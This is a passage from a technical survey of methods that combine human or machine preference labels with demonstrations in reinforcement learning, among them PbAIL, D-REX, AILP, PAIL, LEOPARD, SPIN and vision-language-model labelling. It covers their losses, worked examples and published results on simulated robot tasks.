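where a second network produces α for each pair. Zhang and colleagues put −E[log P] in place of the basic virtual loss. The offline preferences keep the plain Bradley–Terry loss and have no α.

In the last section's example, the agent had found a faster push, but the plain loss worked against its better sample. If the network gives that pair α = 0.2, the loss's push on the pair changes from 0.62 to −0.25, and training raises the agent's sample further above the stored one.

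It is hard to know when α should be low. In the flailing-arm example, the agent's sample also outscored the stored one, but there the virtual preference was right and the reward was wrong. Maximizing the likelihood doesn't distinguish the two cases, because in either one it can lower the agent's reward or lower α.

The reliability of human annotators can be estimated because one person answers many questions and sometimes several people answer the same one. In a virtual preference, the recording is always labelled as better. If α could take any value for every pair, the best fit would set it to 1 wherever the reward model already ranked the recording higher and to 0 everywhere else. P would then equal σ(|Δ|), and a completely wrong reward could fit the virtual preferences as well as the true one. Virtual preferences therefore provide information about the reward only if α is constrained.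 One constraint is that the network has to give similar pairs similar values. Zhang and colleagues also use weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, on five of their seven tasks.

The initialisation phase handles the problem by timing. It treats the virtual preferences as correct while the agent is still bad, so that the reward model learns to score flailing below pushing before α is free to excuse the error. The counterpart of Deep Crowd-BT's initialisation loss, with a target of 1, is

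L_init = L_pref + L_virtual − E[log α(x, x′)],

where the first two terms are the plain losses from the last section. Zhang and colleagues run the phase for 10,000 steps, with behaviour cloning to give the policy a start.

The offline preferences give PbAIL a second protection against the mirrored solution. Reversing every reward and replacing each α with 1 − α leaves the virtual likelihood unchanged, but the reversed rewards fit the offline preferences poorly, because those have no α to adjust. However, the offline preferences cover only recorded behaviour, so a neural network can rank the recordings correctly and still rank the agent's unfamiliar behaviour in reverse order.

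Everything then depends on the recordings being better at first, and there are several ways for that to fail:

- The recordings come from a random policy, so they are no better than an untrained agent.
- The agent starts out competent, for example because someone trained it on a related task. Cloning itself brings the agent closer to the recordings, although compounding errors usually keep it somewhat worse.
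- The recordings vary in quality, and the worst of them are worse than the agent from the beginning.
- The agent discovers a new kind of bad behaviour later. The initialisation phase is only 1% as long as the million steps of training that Zhang and colleagues used, so much of what the agent eventually tries will not have appeared in it.

In the last case, a reward model that scores the new behaviour too highly could cause the reliability network to discount the virtual preferences that would have corrected the error.

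### PbAIL on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested PbAIL on seven tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each task, they recorded 50 trajectories from five agents saved at 20% of their final performance, and called these the novice data. They took one clip from each trajectory, 30 steps long for Pusher and 60 for the other tasks, which gave 1,225 possible pairs. A scripted teacher labelled every pair without errors. Each result below is an average over five runs of a million steps, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the fully trained versions of the recorded agents score 1.

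The "offline only" method fits a reward model to the offline preferences and never updates it. SACfD adds behaviour cloning to that method. CAIL, an imitation method, uses the preferences to select which recordings to copy.

| Task | Recordings | True reward | Offline only | SACfD | CAIL | PbAIL without α | PbAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.23 | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
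| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Pusher | 0.37 | 0.93 | −4.23 | −4.55 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The best evidence for estimating reliability comes from testing the method without α. This version scored within 0.07 of the recordings on six tasks and did no better than a random policy on Walker2d. The last section's analysis explains why: an agent that fully trusts virtual preferences learns to imitate. Adding α raised the Hopper score from 0.31 to 1.13 and gave large gains on Ant, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Pusher. The gain on HumanoidStandup, from 0.55 to 0.64, is smaller than the variation between runs.

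On Swimmer, adding α made the agent worse. PbAIL scored 0.12, below both the version without α (0.30) and the recordings (0.28). The network may have learned to rate correct virtual preferences as unreliable, but the runs varied so much (standard deviation 0.19) that the cause is hard to identify.

On Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, PbAIL beat the agent trained on the true reward. But PbAIL had 50 recordings to learn from, while the other agent could learn only by exploring, so the result doesn't mean that PbAIL's learned reward was better than the true one.

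PbAIL's settings may also have helped it. Zhang and colleagues tuned the strength of weight decay separately for each task. The methods that learn a reward used the same weight decay for the reward model, but only PbAIL had a reliability network to tune. If Zhang and colleagues chose the values by true return, someone without a ground-truth reward could not repeat the tuning.

Virtual preferences improved the reward model where it had been weakest. On the rank-correlation test described in the last section, PbAIL's predicted returns ordered the early agents' trajectories well on Ant, HalfCheetah and Pusher. SACfD did better than offline preferences alone on Ant but not on Pusher. The test covers only the early stage of training, when most virtual preferences are true, so it doesn't measure how accurate the reward or α is once the agent has overtaken the recordings, which is when α matters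 most.

### Fewer preferences, better recordings and human labels

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 offline preferences, and again with better recordings and the full 1,225.

| Task | PbAIL, 300 preferences | CAIL, 300 preferences | Better recordings | PbAIL on them | CAIL on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
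| Hopper | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Pusher | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.10 |
| Swimmer | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

With 300 preferences, PbAIL's average over the seven tasks fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while CAIL's stayed at about 0.5. HalfCheetah dropped from 0.76 to 0.14 and Walker2d from 0.58 to 0.15, both below the recordings' scores. PbAIL relies on offline preferences to detect when the agent has done better than its data, so it makes sense that it does worse when they are scarce. But the 300 pairs came from only 25 of the 50 clips, so the teacher also judged less varied behaviour, and the test cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of having fewer labels.

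The better recordings mix novice data with data from other saved agents. Those agents reached 50% of final performance according to the main text, but only 20%, the same as the novices, according to the appendix. The main text is probably right, because the recordings' average return rose from 0.31 to 0.42, and adding a second set of novices would have left it about the same.

PbAIL did not benefit from the improvement. Its average was 0.64, compared with 0.67 on the novice data, and it scored best on three tasks instead of five. SACfD did best on Ant and Walker2d, with 0.74 and 0.71, though it produced no valid result on HumanoidStandup. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PbAIL suits cases where preferences are easier to collect than good demonstrations, and that imitation is better when good demonstrations are available.

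The only test with human preferences is in an appendix. It uses two kinds of recordings for each of two robots. The "medium-expert" data combine recordings of a moderately good policy with recordings of an expert, and the "medium-replay" data were recorded during the training of a moderately good policy.

| Dataset | Recordings | True reward | Offline only | SACfD | CAIL | PbAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
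| Hopper, medium-expert | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.44 | −0.01 |

CAIL did better than PbAIL on three of the four datasets, and PbAIL's lead on the fourth is far smaller than the variation between runs. PbAIL also scored below the recordings on three of the four. The true-reward column is not a reliable upper bound here, since its score is 0.66 for one Hopper dataset and 0.14 for the other.

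The medium-expert results fit the pattern that imitation works best with good recordings. That pattern doesn't explain the worst result, which was on Walker2d's medium-replay data. Those recordings were only slightly better than a random policy, so the assumption that they beat the agent at first was weakest there. Errors in the human labels are another possible cause. PbAIL estimates the reliability of its virtual preferences but treats every offline preference as correct, so a mistaken human label has its full effect on the reward model. Deep Crowd-BT's model could also be applied to the human labels, but the offline preferences would then have their own α, and PbAIL would lose its second protection against the mirrored reward unless some labels were known to be right.

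## Other ways to combine preferences with demonstrations

PbAIL assumes that stored behaviour is better than the agent's own, so it must estimate when this stops being true. Other methods also combine preferences with demonstrations (recorded examples to follow), but change the assumption so that it holds for longer or matters less.

### D-REX: making behaviour worse on purpose

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate comparisons without any annotator. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

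1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Run it repeatedly, adding more random noise each time.
3. Label each trajectory as better than those with more noise.
4. Fit a reward model to these labels and train an agent on it.

The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry one, −log σ(G(τ) − G(τ′)), where τ′ is the noisier trajectory.

D-REX doesn't compare trajectories from the agent being trained, so its labels do not become false as the agent improves. The demonstrator also doesn't have to be good. Suppose a robot arm trained by behavioral cloning pushes a cylinder to its target in 60% of attempts, 40% with a little noise added to its actions, and 10% with a lot. The reward model can learn what separates the better attempts from the worse ones, and an agent trained on it may then succeed more than 60% of the time.

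The labels are right only if noise makes the behaviour worse. Noise can hardly worsen a clone that almost never succeeds, and if the clone tends to get stuck, random movements may even help. Noise also makes movements jerky, so a reward model could fit every label by rewarding smoothness. Because no comparison includes the trained agent's own behaviour, nothing corrects the reward model when the agent finds behaviour that the model scores too highly.

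### AILP: a second loss for preferences

*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) adds a preference loss to adversarial imitation. The two are hard to combine because the discriminator's output changes as the agent learns, while a preference between two trajectories stays fixed. Once the agent matches the demonstrations, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything and cannot rank trajectories.

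Their method, AILP, trains a network φ(s, a) to estimate log π(a | s) − log q(a | s), where π is the agent's current policy and q is the demonstrator's. Subtracting φ from log π(a | s) leaves log q(a | s), which does not depend on the agent. For example, if the agent picks an action with probability 0.5 and the demonstrator with probability 0.1, φ should be log 5 = 1.61, and log 0.5 − 1.61 = −2.30. If the agent's probability falls to 0.2, φ falls to 0.69 and the result is still −2.30. Adding this quantity up over a trajectory gives a score R, and the full loss is

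L = −E[log σ(φ)] over the agent's samples − E[log(1 − σ(φ))] over the demonstrations + α E[max(0, R(worse) − R(better))].

(The formula in the version submitted for review has the agent's samples and the demonstrations the other way round. Taken literally, it would reward the agent for avoiding the demonstrations.)

The last term is a hinge loss. It is zero once the preferred trajectory has the higher score, while the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening the gap between the scores. Taranovic and colleagues found the Bradley–Terry version unstable and attribute this to pairs of similar quality. When the scores contradict a label, the hinge loss has the same gradient with respect to the score difference, however large that difference is. A wrong label therefore stops affecting training only when the model ranks the pair as the label does. Their scripted teacher made no errors, so the experiments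 do not show how much this matters.

The imitation loss trains the policy to copy the demonstrator, but preferences can correct this. Taranovic and colleagues varied the amounts of preference and demonstration data on a task where a robot arm opens a window. The imperfect demonstrations came from partly trained policies that usually failed. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| New preferences per 5,000 steps | No demonstrations | 1 expert | 9 expert | 1 imperfect | 9 imperfect |
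|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55 | 87 | 7 | 28 |
| 1 | 8 | 77 | 88 | 75 | 92 |
| 5 | 65 | 85 | 92 | 83 | 93 |
| 20 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 95 |

With nine imperfect demonstrations, adding one preference per 5,000 steps, or 160 over a run of 800,000 steps, raised success from 28% to 92%. With 20 preferences per 5,000 steps, the demonstrations made no visible difference to the final result. The numbers are noisy, since success with three expert demonstrations at the higher rate was only 82%.

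AILP's weak point is the balance between its losses. With α = 0.1 it behaved as if trained without preferences, and with α = 100 as if trained without demonstrations. The agent also maximises −φ alone, because including log π made its value estimates unreliable, so the quantity it maximises differs slightly from the one the preferences constrain.

### Weighting the demonstrations

Another approach is to keep imitating but choose what to imitate. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) does this with CAIL, which has an inner and an outer loss:

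choose weights w to minimise L_outer(θ(w)), where θ(w) minimises Σ wᵢ L_inner(θ; demonstration i).

The inner loss is an ordinary imitation loss on the weighted demonstrations. The outer loss evaluates the resulting model, for example by how well its ranking of the demonstrations matches the annotators' ranking. If annotators prefer demonstration A to B but a model trained with equal weights scores B higher, the outer loss is high, and moving weight from B to A reduces it.

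CAIL needs no optimal demonstrations, but some of the recordings must contain useful behaviour, and the demonstrator must have the same dynamics as the agent, so a robot with longer arms would not qualify. Preferences affect only the weights, which may explain why CAIL coped better than PbAIL when Zhang and colleagues cut the preferences to 300. This also limits CAIL, because the preferences never apply to anything new the agent does.

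Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, address that limit by adding the agent's own best attempts to the demonstrations. Their method, PAIL, repeats this cycle:

1. Ask for a few preferences between segments of the demonstrations, and fit a reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Give each demonstration τ a weight proportional to exp(r(τ)/β), where r(τ) is its predicted return.
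3. Train the agent by adversarial imitation of the weighted set.
4. Add recent agent trajectories to the set, favouring those with high predicted returns.

If three demonstrations have predicted returns of 10, 5 and 0, β = 5 gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, while β = 1 gives the best one more than 99%. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best demonstrator. Two terms in the bound move in opposite directions as β changes, because a small β suppresses bad demonstrations but exaggerates accidental differences between equally good ones.

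PAIL's agent never maximises the preference reward directly, because that reward is less accurate outside the demonstrations. On Walker2d, the reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.91 on PAIL's demonstrations but only 0.65 and 0.70 on the replay buffers of two other methods. On a running cheetah, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.12 and 0.60. PbAIL tries to correct this weakness with virtual preferences, while PAIL mostly avoids it by using the reward where it is accurate.

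Cao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of robot and dataset, with a scripted teacher and five runs each. Scores are normalised returns.

| Method | 15 MuJoCo datasets, 60 preferences | Same, 1,400 preferences | 3 DMControl datasets, 60 preferences | Same, 1,400 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| PEBBLE after cloning | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| AILP | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
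| PAIL | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

With 60 preferences, PAIL beat the best single demonstration in 16 of the 18 cases. On one Walker2d dataset, just two preferences raised its score by almost 0.4, and going beyond 20 made little further difference. PAIL's lead over PEBBLE is harder to interpret, because PEBBLE's Hopper score fell from 0.78 with 60 preferences to 0.29 with 1,400. Adding error-free labels should not lower a well-tuned method's score.

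The demonstration set improves along with the agent, so it can remain a useful target long after the original recordings stop being useful. But if the reward model overrates one of the agent's bad attempts, that attempt will enter the set and the agent will imitate it. Further preferences on the enlarged set can correct this if they are accurate, but Cao and colleagues leave noisy preferences to future work. PAIL also weights whole trajectories, so it cannot keep the good part of a trajectory and discard the rest.

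### LEOPARD: one ranking for everything

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) translate every kind of feedback into statements that one trajectory ranks below another. Their method, LEOPARD, needs only one type of loss.

| Feedback | Translation |
|---|---|
| An annotator prefers A to B | B ranks below A |
| Positive demonstration | Every agent trajectory ranks below it |
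| Negative demonstration, showing what to avoid | It ranks below every agent trajectory |
| Ranking among demonstrations | The same ranking |

For each trajectory τ, LEOPARD computes the probability of choosing it from a set that contains τ and everything ranked below it:

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / [exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))], summed over all τ′ below τ,

where R is the predicted return and β measures how consistent the source of the feedback is. The loss adds up −log P(τ), plus a penalty on rewards that jump from one step to the next. For a single preference, the formula is exactly the Bradley–Terry model.

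Suppose two ranked demonstrations have predicted returns of 3 and 2, two agent trajectories have 1 and 0, and β is 1. The probability that the better demonstration ranks above the other three trajectories is e³/(e³ + e² + e + 1) = 0.64. The probability that the other demonstration ranks above both agent trajectories is 0.67. The corresponding losses are 0.44 and 0.41. If an annotator also preferred the first agent trajectory to the second, that comparison would add 0.31 to the loss.

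Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the learned reward matches every ranking in the feedback. A loss that low is not necessary, since the order in the example is correct with a total loss of 1.16. If two pieces of feedback contradict each other, no reward model can bring the total below 0.69.

A simpler formula would ask only that the demonstrations as a group beat the agent's trajectories. Take three behaviours, A, B and C, where C is best, B is second and the agent currently does A. With demonstrations of B and C and predicted returns of 5 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C, the group formula gives

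(e¹⁰ + e⁰) / (e¹⁰ + e⁰ + e⁵) = 0.993,

a loss of only 0.007, although the reward wrongly ranks A above B. If the agent has to learn B on the way to C, this reward can trap it at A. LEOPARD compares B with A separately, at a loss of 5.0, so training corrects the mistake.

### The comparison over 16 runs

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four tasks, with 16 random seeds for each method. They trained agents on the ground-truth reward to produce the demonstrations, and sampled preferences from the Bradley–Terry model, so some labels were wrong. Every method got half as many preferences and half as many demonstrations as usual. In the table, "sequential" means learning a reward from the demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on preferences. The figures are final true rewards, and those for AILP and the sequential method come from the best of several training settings on each task.

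| Task | LEOPARD | AILP | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,650 | 25 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | −172 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 2,630 | 150 | −766 |

LEOPARD's standard errors were 386, 116, 50 and 322, so noise does not explain its lead. Part of the lead may come from the set-up, because only LEOPARD could use the rankings among demonstrations. Brown and colleagues also rebuilt AILP without its exploratory pretraining or its method of choosing queries, although they point out that LEOPARD could use both. On Cliff Walking, they excluded runs with extremely low scores, including two of LEOPARD's 16.

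Mixing types of feedback helped less consistently. Compared with a full set of positive demonstrations, the half-and-half mixture raised LEOPARD's score on HalfCheetah from 5,020 to 5,650 and on Cliff Walking from 580 to 670, but lowered it on Ant from 3,000 to 2,630 and on Lunar Lander from −34 to −140. Replacing some positive demonstrations with negative ones was riskier. The score fell to 2,870 on HalfCheetah and 754 on Ant, though it rose to 883 on Cliff Walking, the best result in that environment.

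The experiment does not test what happens when the agent outperforms its demonstrations. LEOPARD ranks positive demonstrations above the agent's current and future behaviour. PbAIL starts from the same assumption but adds a reliability estimate. In the example above, suppose the agent finds a trajectory with a true return of 4, and the model scores it correctly. The loss on the two demonstrations rises from 0.85 to 3.64. Both demonstrations now push the new trajectory's score down, with strengths of 0.64 and 0.83 before LEOPARD rescales the losses for the amount of data.

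Brown and colleagues encountered the reverse of this problem. In Cliff Walking, an untrained agent can do as badly as the negative demonstrations, so it would be wrong to rank its trajectories above them. For that task, they dropped the rule and ranked negative demonstrations only below positive ones. Someone using LEOPARD could similarly stop ranking positive demonstrations above the agent's trajectories once annotators start to prefer the agent's, but the method does not do this automatically.

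### Using a demonstration to find the steps that matter

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, never rank demonstrations against anything. They use them to decide which steps of a segment deserve credit for a preference. For each step, their method, SPW, finds the most similar state and action in an expert demonstration and measures the distance d. The step's weight is

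w_t = exp(−d_t/τ) / Σ exp(−d_k/τ), summed over all steps k in the segment,

where τ is a temperature. The method then replaces the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with the weighted sum Σ w_t r(s_t, a_t).

If a segment's three steps have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and τ = 0.5, their weights are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. Training then changes the first step's reward about six times as much as the third's, raising both if annotators prefer this segment and lowering both if they prefer the other. This could penalize good steps more than bad ones. If a robot approaches a handle as an expert would and then lets go, the approach loses more reward than the mistake. Preferred segments that contain the same approach can offset this error.

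Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight robot-arm tasks, entirely offline, with one expert demonstration. With 100 preferences, SPW succeeded in 62% of attempts on average, compared with 54% for the best method that used preferences alone and 45% for a standard reward model. With 200, the figures were 69%, 56% and 42%. The largest gain was on closing a box, where success with 100 preferences was 47% compared with 17%. The other methods did not have the demonstration, so the results are stronger evidence that one demonstration helps than that SPW is the best way to use it.

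### Do AILP's two losses conflict?

Gao and colleagues argue that AILP's imitation and preference losses interfere with each other and make training unstable. This is plausible because when annotators prefer behaviour that is rare in the demonstrations, the preference loss raises its score while the imitation loss lowers it. Taranovic and colleagues had already found that combining a changing discriminator with fixed preferences worked badly without their correction.

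The results from other groups fit the objection but do not prove it. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, AILP trained on demonstrations alone scored 554 on Cliff Walking, −100 on Lunar Lander and 555 on Ant. Replacing half of the demonstrations with preferences lowered these scores to −172, −684 and 150. LEOPARD's score also fell on Lunar Lander, though by much less, and on Ant, by almost as much. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, going from 60 to 1,400 preferences did not help AILP. Yet in the original window experiment, preferences helped a great deal, especially with imperfect demonstrations, where a conflict should be strongest. Poor tuning of α could explain the later results just as well as a conflict could.

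The more recent *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests AILP in an unusual role, adapting it to generate difficult traffic for training a simulated driver. The demonstrations were recordings of real traffic, while the preferences favoured traffic that lowered the driver's return, so the two inputs encouraged different behaviour by design.

| How the researchers generated the traffic | Share of drives that crashed | Route completed |
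|---|---|---|
| Replayed from recordings | 34.4% | 67.2% |
| Hard cases selected, no preference learning | 31.4% | 69.0% |
| Adapted AILP | 29.1% | 70.7% |
| Their own method, with pairwise preferences updated during training | 25.5% | 74.3% |

AILP improved on training without preference learning despite its opposing inputs. It did worse than the researchers' own method, but the two methods also update the traffic generator differently, so the gap can't be attributed solely to a conflict between losses.

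### Human answers against the model's own

Some methods for training language models closely resemble learning from virtual preferences. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of an answer y, where π is the model being trained and π_ref is an earlier copy of it, and uses this reward in the Bradley–Terry loss.

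SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), starts with prompts and human-written answers. In each round, the model writes its own answer y′ to each prompt, and training treats the human answer y as better:

L = −log σ(λ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − λ log(π(y′)/π_t(y′))),

where π_t is the model from the previous round. SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 without any new human labels.

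The formula also shows where the gains end. If the model could represent any distribution, the best solution in each round would be

π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y) · (p_human(y)/π_t(y))^(1/λ).

With λ = 1, this is exactly the distribution of human answers. If the human answers to some question are correct 70% of the time, a model that is right 50% of the time improves to 70%, but one that is right 90% of the time drops to 70%. Once the two distributions match, training on this loss no longer changes the model. SPIN therefore suits a model that is clearly worse than its references, and further rounds harm the model once it is better than they are.

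DITTO, from *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), adapts a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten examples. It ranks the person's examples above the current model's answers, and the current model's answers above those of earlier copies. The second ranking resembles D-REX's, except that the lower-ranked answers come from models with less training rather than more noise. It is wrong if a round of training makes the model worse. In head-to-head comparisons, DITTO's win rate was on average 19 percentage points higher than that of prompting with examples, ordinary fine-tuning and other self-play methods. Assuming that demonstrations are better than the model's answers is safer in DITTO than in SPIN, because a person's own writing is close to the best possible example of their style, whereas a model can easily surpass a reference answer in accuracy.

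### Newer methods

No direct extension of PbAIL appears to have come out by December 2026. Brown and colleagues do not cite PbAIL, although their rule for positive demonstrations is almost the same. Recent work has instead narrowed the situations in which a demonstration counts as better.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes TakeAD, which builds preference pairs from moments when an expert takes over from the system. Experts usually intervene because the system is about to make a mistake, so their driving is likely to be better at those moments, even if the system drives better on average. As the system improves, experts take over less often, which leaves fewer comparisons to collect. The survey also describes DriveDPO, which scores trajectories by safety rules as well as by similarity to human driving, so a dangerous human trajectory is not necessarily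 preferred.

Imitation and preferences can also complement each other. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a driving model started with a score of 7.29 on a measure based on human ratings. DPO on preferences from a vision-language model raised this to 7.44, imitation of the trajectory people rated highest raised it to 7.84, and the two together raised it to 8.16. With human preferences instead of the vision-language model's, the combination scored 8.01. The predicted paths started with an average error of 3.1 metres, which DPO alone increased to 3.8 and the combination reduced to 2.9.

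Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use good and bad demonstrations offline, without preferences. They minimise

KL(d ‖ d_good) − α KL(d ‖ d_bad),

where d describes how often the agent visits each state and action, and KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions. The agent moves towards the good examples and away from the bad. Hoang and colleagues prove that the problem stays convex, meaning that it has no misleading local optima in d, as long as α is at most 1. Bad examples should therefore count for no more than good ones, which is a useful caution given how much negative demonstrations hurt LEOPARD on two tasks. Their target is still the good demonstrations, so the method has no means of recognising behaviour that is better than both.

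### Choosing a method

The preference counts below come from experiments, nearly all of which used scripted teachers. Real annotators would probably need to supply more preferences.

| Preferences available | Demonstrations | Access to the environment | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A few, imperfect but partly successful | Simulator | D-REX | Noise does not make the behaviour worse |
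| 20 to 60, some during training | About ten, of mixed quality | Simulator | PAIL | The agent's bad attempts enter the demonstrations |
| About 300, all collected beforehand | Mixed, with some useful behaviour | Simulator | CAIL | The preferences do not cover new behaviour |
| 1,000 or more, all collected beforehand | Poor, but better than an untrained agent | Simulator | PbAIL | The reliability estimates are wrong |
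| Regular batches during training | Much better than the agent is likely to become | Simulator | LEOPARD | The agent overtakes the demonstrations |
| Regular batches during training | One or more, possibly unsuccessful | Simulator | AILP | The two losses need careful balancing |
| 100 to 200, all collected beforehand | One expert example, plus other recordings | None | SPW | Blame falls on the wrong steps |
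| None | Many human answers, better than the model's | Model can generate answers | SPIN | The model overtakes the answers |
| None | Fewer than ten examples of one person's writing | Model can generate answers | DITTO | A later copy of the model is worse than an earlier one |

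## Getting preference labels from AI models and unlabelled data

A scripted teacher can label pairs only if somebody has already written the reward function. For a new task, the labels have to come from people or from a cheaper source, such as an AI model that looks at the behaviour or an algorithm that extends a few labels to many unlabelled pairs.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) set the pattern for getting preferences from one:

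1. Draw two segments and render them as images.
2. Give the model the images and a short description of the task, such as "to open the drawer", and ask it to describe and compare them.
3. Feed that answer back and ask for a label: first better, second better or no preference.
4. Discard the pairs without a preference.
5. Fit a reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss, and train the agent on it.

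RL-VLM-F compared single images, and one image may not show whether a gripper is approaching a handle or moving away from it. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead used the first, middle and last frames of each segment. Thirty frames would have shown more but made each query much slower. With three frames, Google's Gemini labelled 10,000 pairs in about ten hours.

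Their method, PLARE, also drops the reward model. It scores a segment by how likely the policy is to take the actions in it,

S = α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

and minimises

L = −log [exp S(better) / (exp S(better) + exp(λ S(worse)))],

where α and λ are constants. With λ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry loss with log-probabilities in place of rewards. Suppose α and γ are also 1, and the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other segment 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.2 and 0.3, so the predicted probability of the label is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. Training raises it by making the preferred actions more likely and the others less so.

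The table gives success rates in per cent on four simulated robot-arm tasks, all learned offline. RL-VLM-F used the same labels as PLARE, and the last column gives the results of PLARE's learning algorithm with ground-truth labels.

| Task | No preference | Accuracy of the other labels | Behaviour cloning | RL-VLM-F | PLARE | Ground-truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3% | 70% | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
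| Sweep a puck into a hole | 11% | 69% | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Slide a plate | 36% | 81% | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Open a door | 10% | 70% | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |

About 30% of the labels were wrong on three of the tasks. If those errors were random, 10,000 labels would be about as informative as 1,600 correct ones. The errors are probably not random, because every pair comes from the same camera and the model can make the same mistake many times. Compared with ground-truth labels, the errors lowered success by 2 points on the drawer task and 18.5 on the sweeping task, although the error rates were almost the same. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much label errors will reduce success.

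PLARE's lead over RL-VLM-F may be somewhat inflated. Luu and colleagues chose PLARE's dropout rate (the share of network units switched off at random during training) separately for each task, based on the results. They also ran RL-VLM-F offline, although its designers meant it for online training.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

A comparison of two segments yields at most one bit of information. When both segments are equally bad, a vision-language model may label one as better anyway, or it may return no preference, which wastes the query. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ERL-VLM, a method that asks the model to rate one segment at a time, for example as "bad", "average" or "good". ERL-VLM rescales the predicted returns in each training batch to lie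 between 0 and 1 and divides that range into one interval per rating. Training moves each segment's predicted return towards the interval for its rating.

Ratings can be unevenly distributed, a problem that comparisons mostly avoid. Early in training nearly every segment is bad, so all the segments in a batch can have the same rating, and the reward model learns to predict that rating for everything. To counter this, ERL-VLM draws every batch from all the ratings and gives the rare ones more weight.

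It also replaces cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which is 2(1 − p) when the model gives the recorded rating a probability of p. Suppose there are two ratings and p is 0.01. The gradient with respect to the difference between the two ratings' scores has a magnitude of 0.99 for cross-entropy but only about 0.02 for the absolute error. A recorded rating that the model strongly contradicts therefore has almost no effect on training, whether the rating is right or wrong. This change helped more than any other in Luu and colleagues' tests, while softening the labels by 10% did not help.

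With equal numbers of queries, ERL-VLM did better than RL-VLM-F and the other baselines on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks. The gap was largest in a simulated household, where 1,500 queries were split across 20 tasks, 75 each, and RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing. Two rating levels worked best for the sweeping task, where the puck is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer task, where the drawer can be partly open. Four levels did worse on both. Each result is an average of only three runs.

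### Sending the difficult pairs to a person

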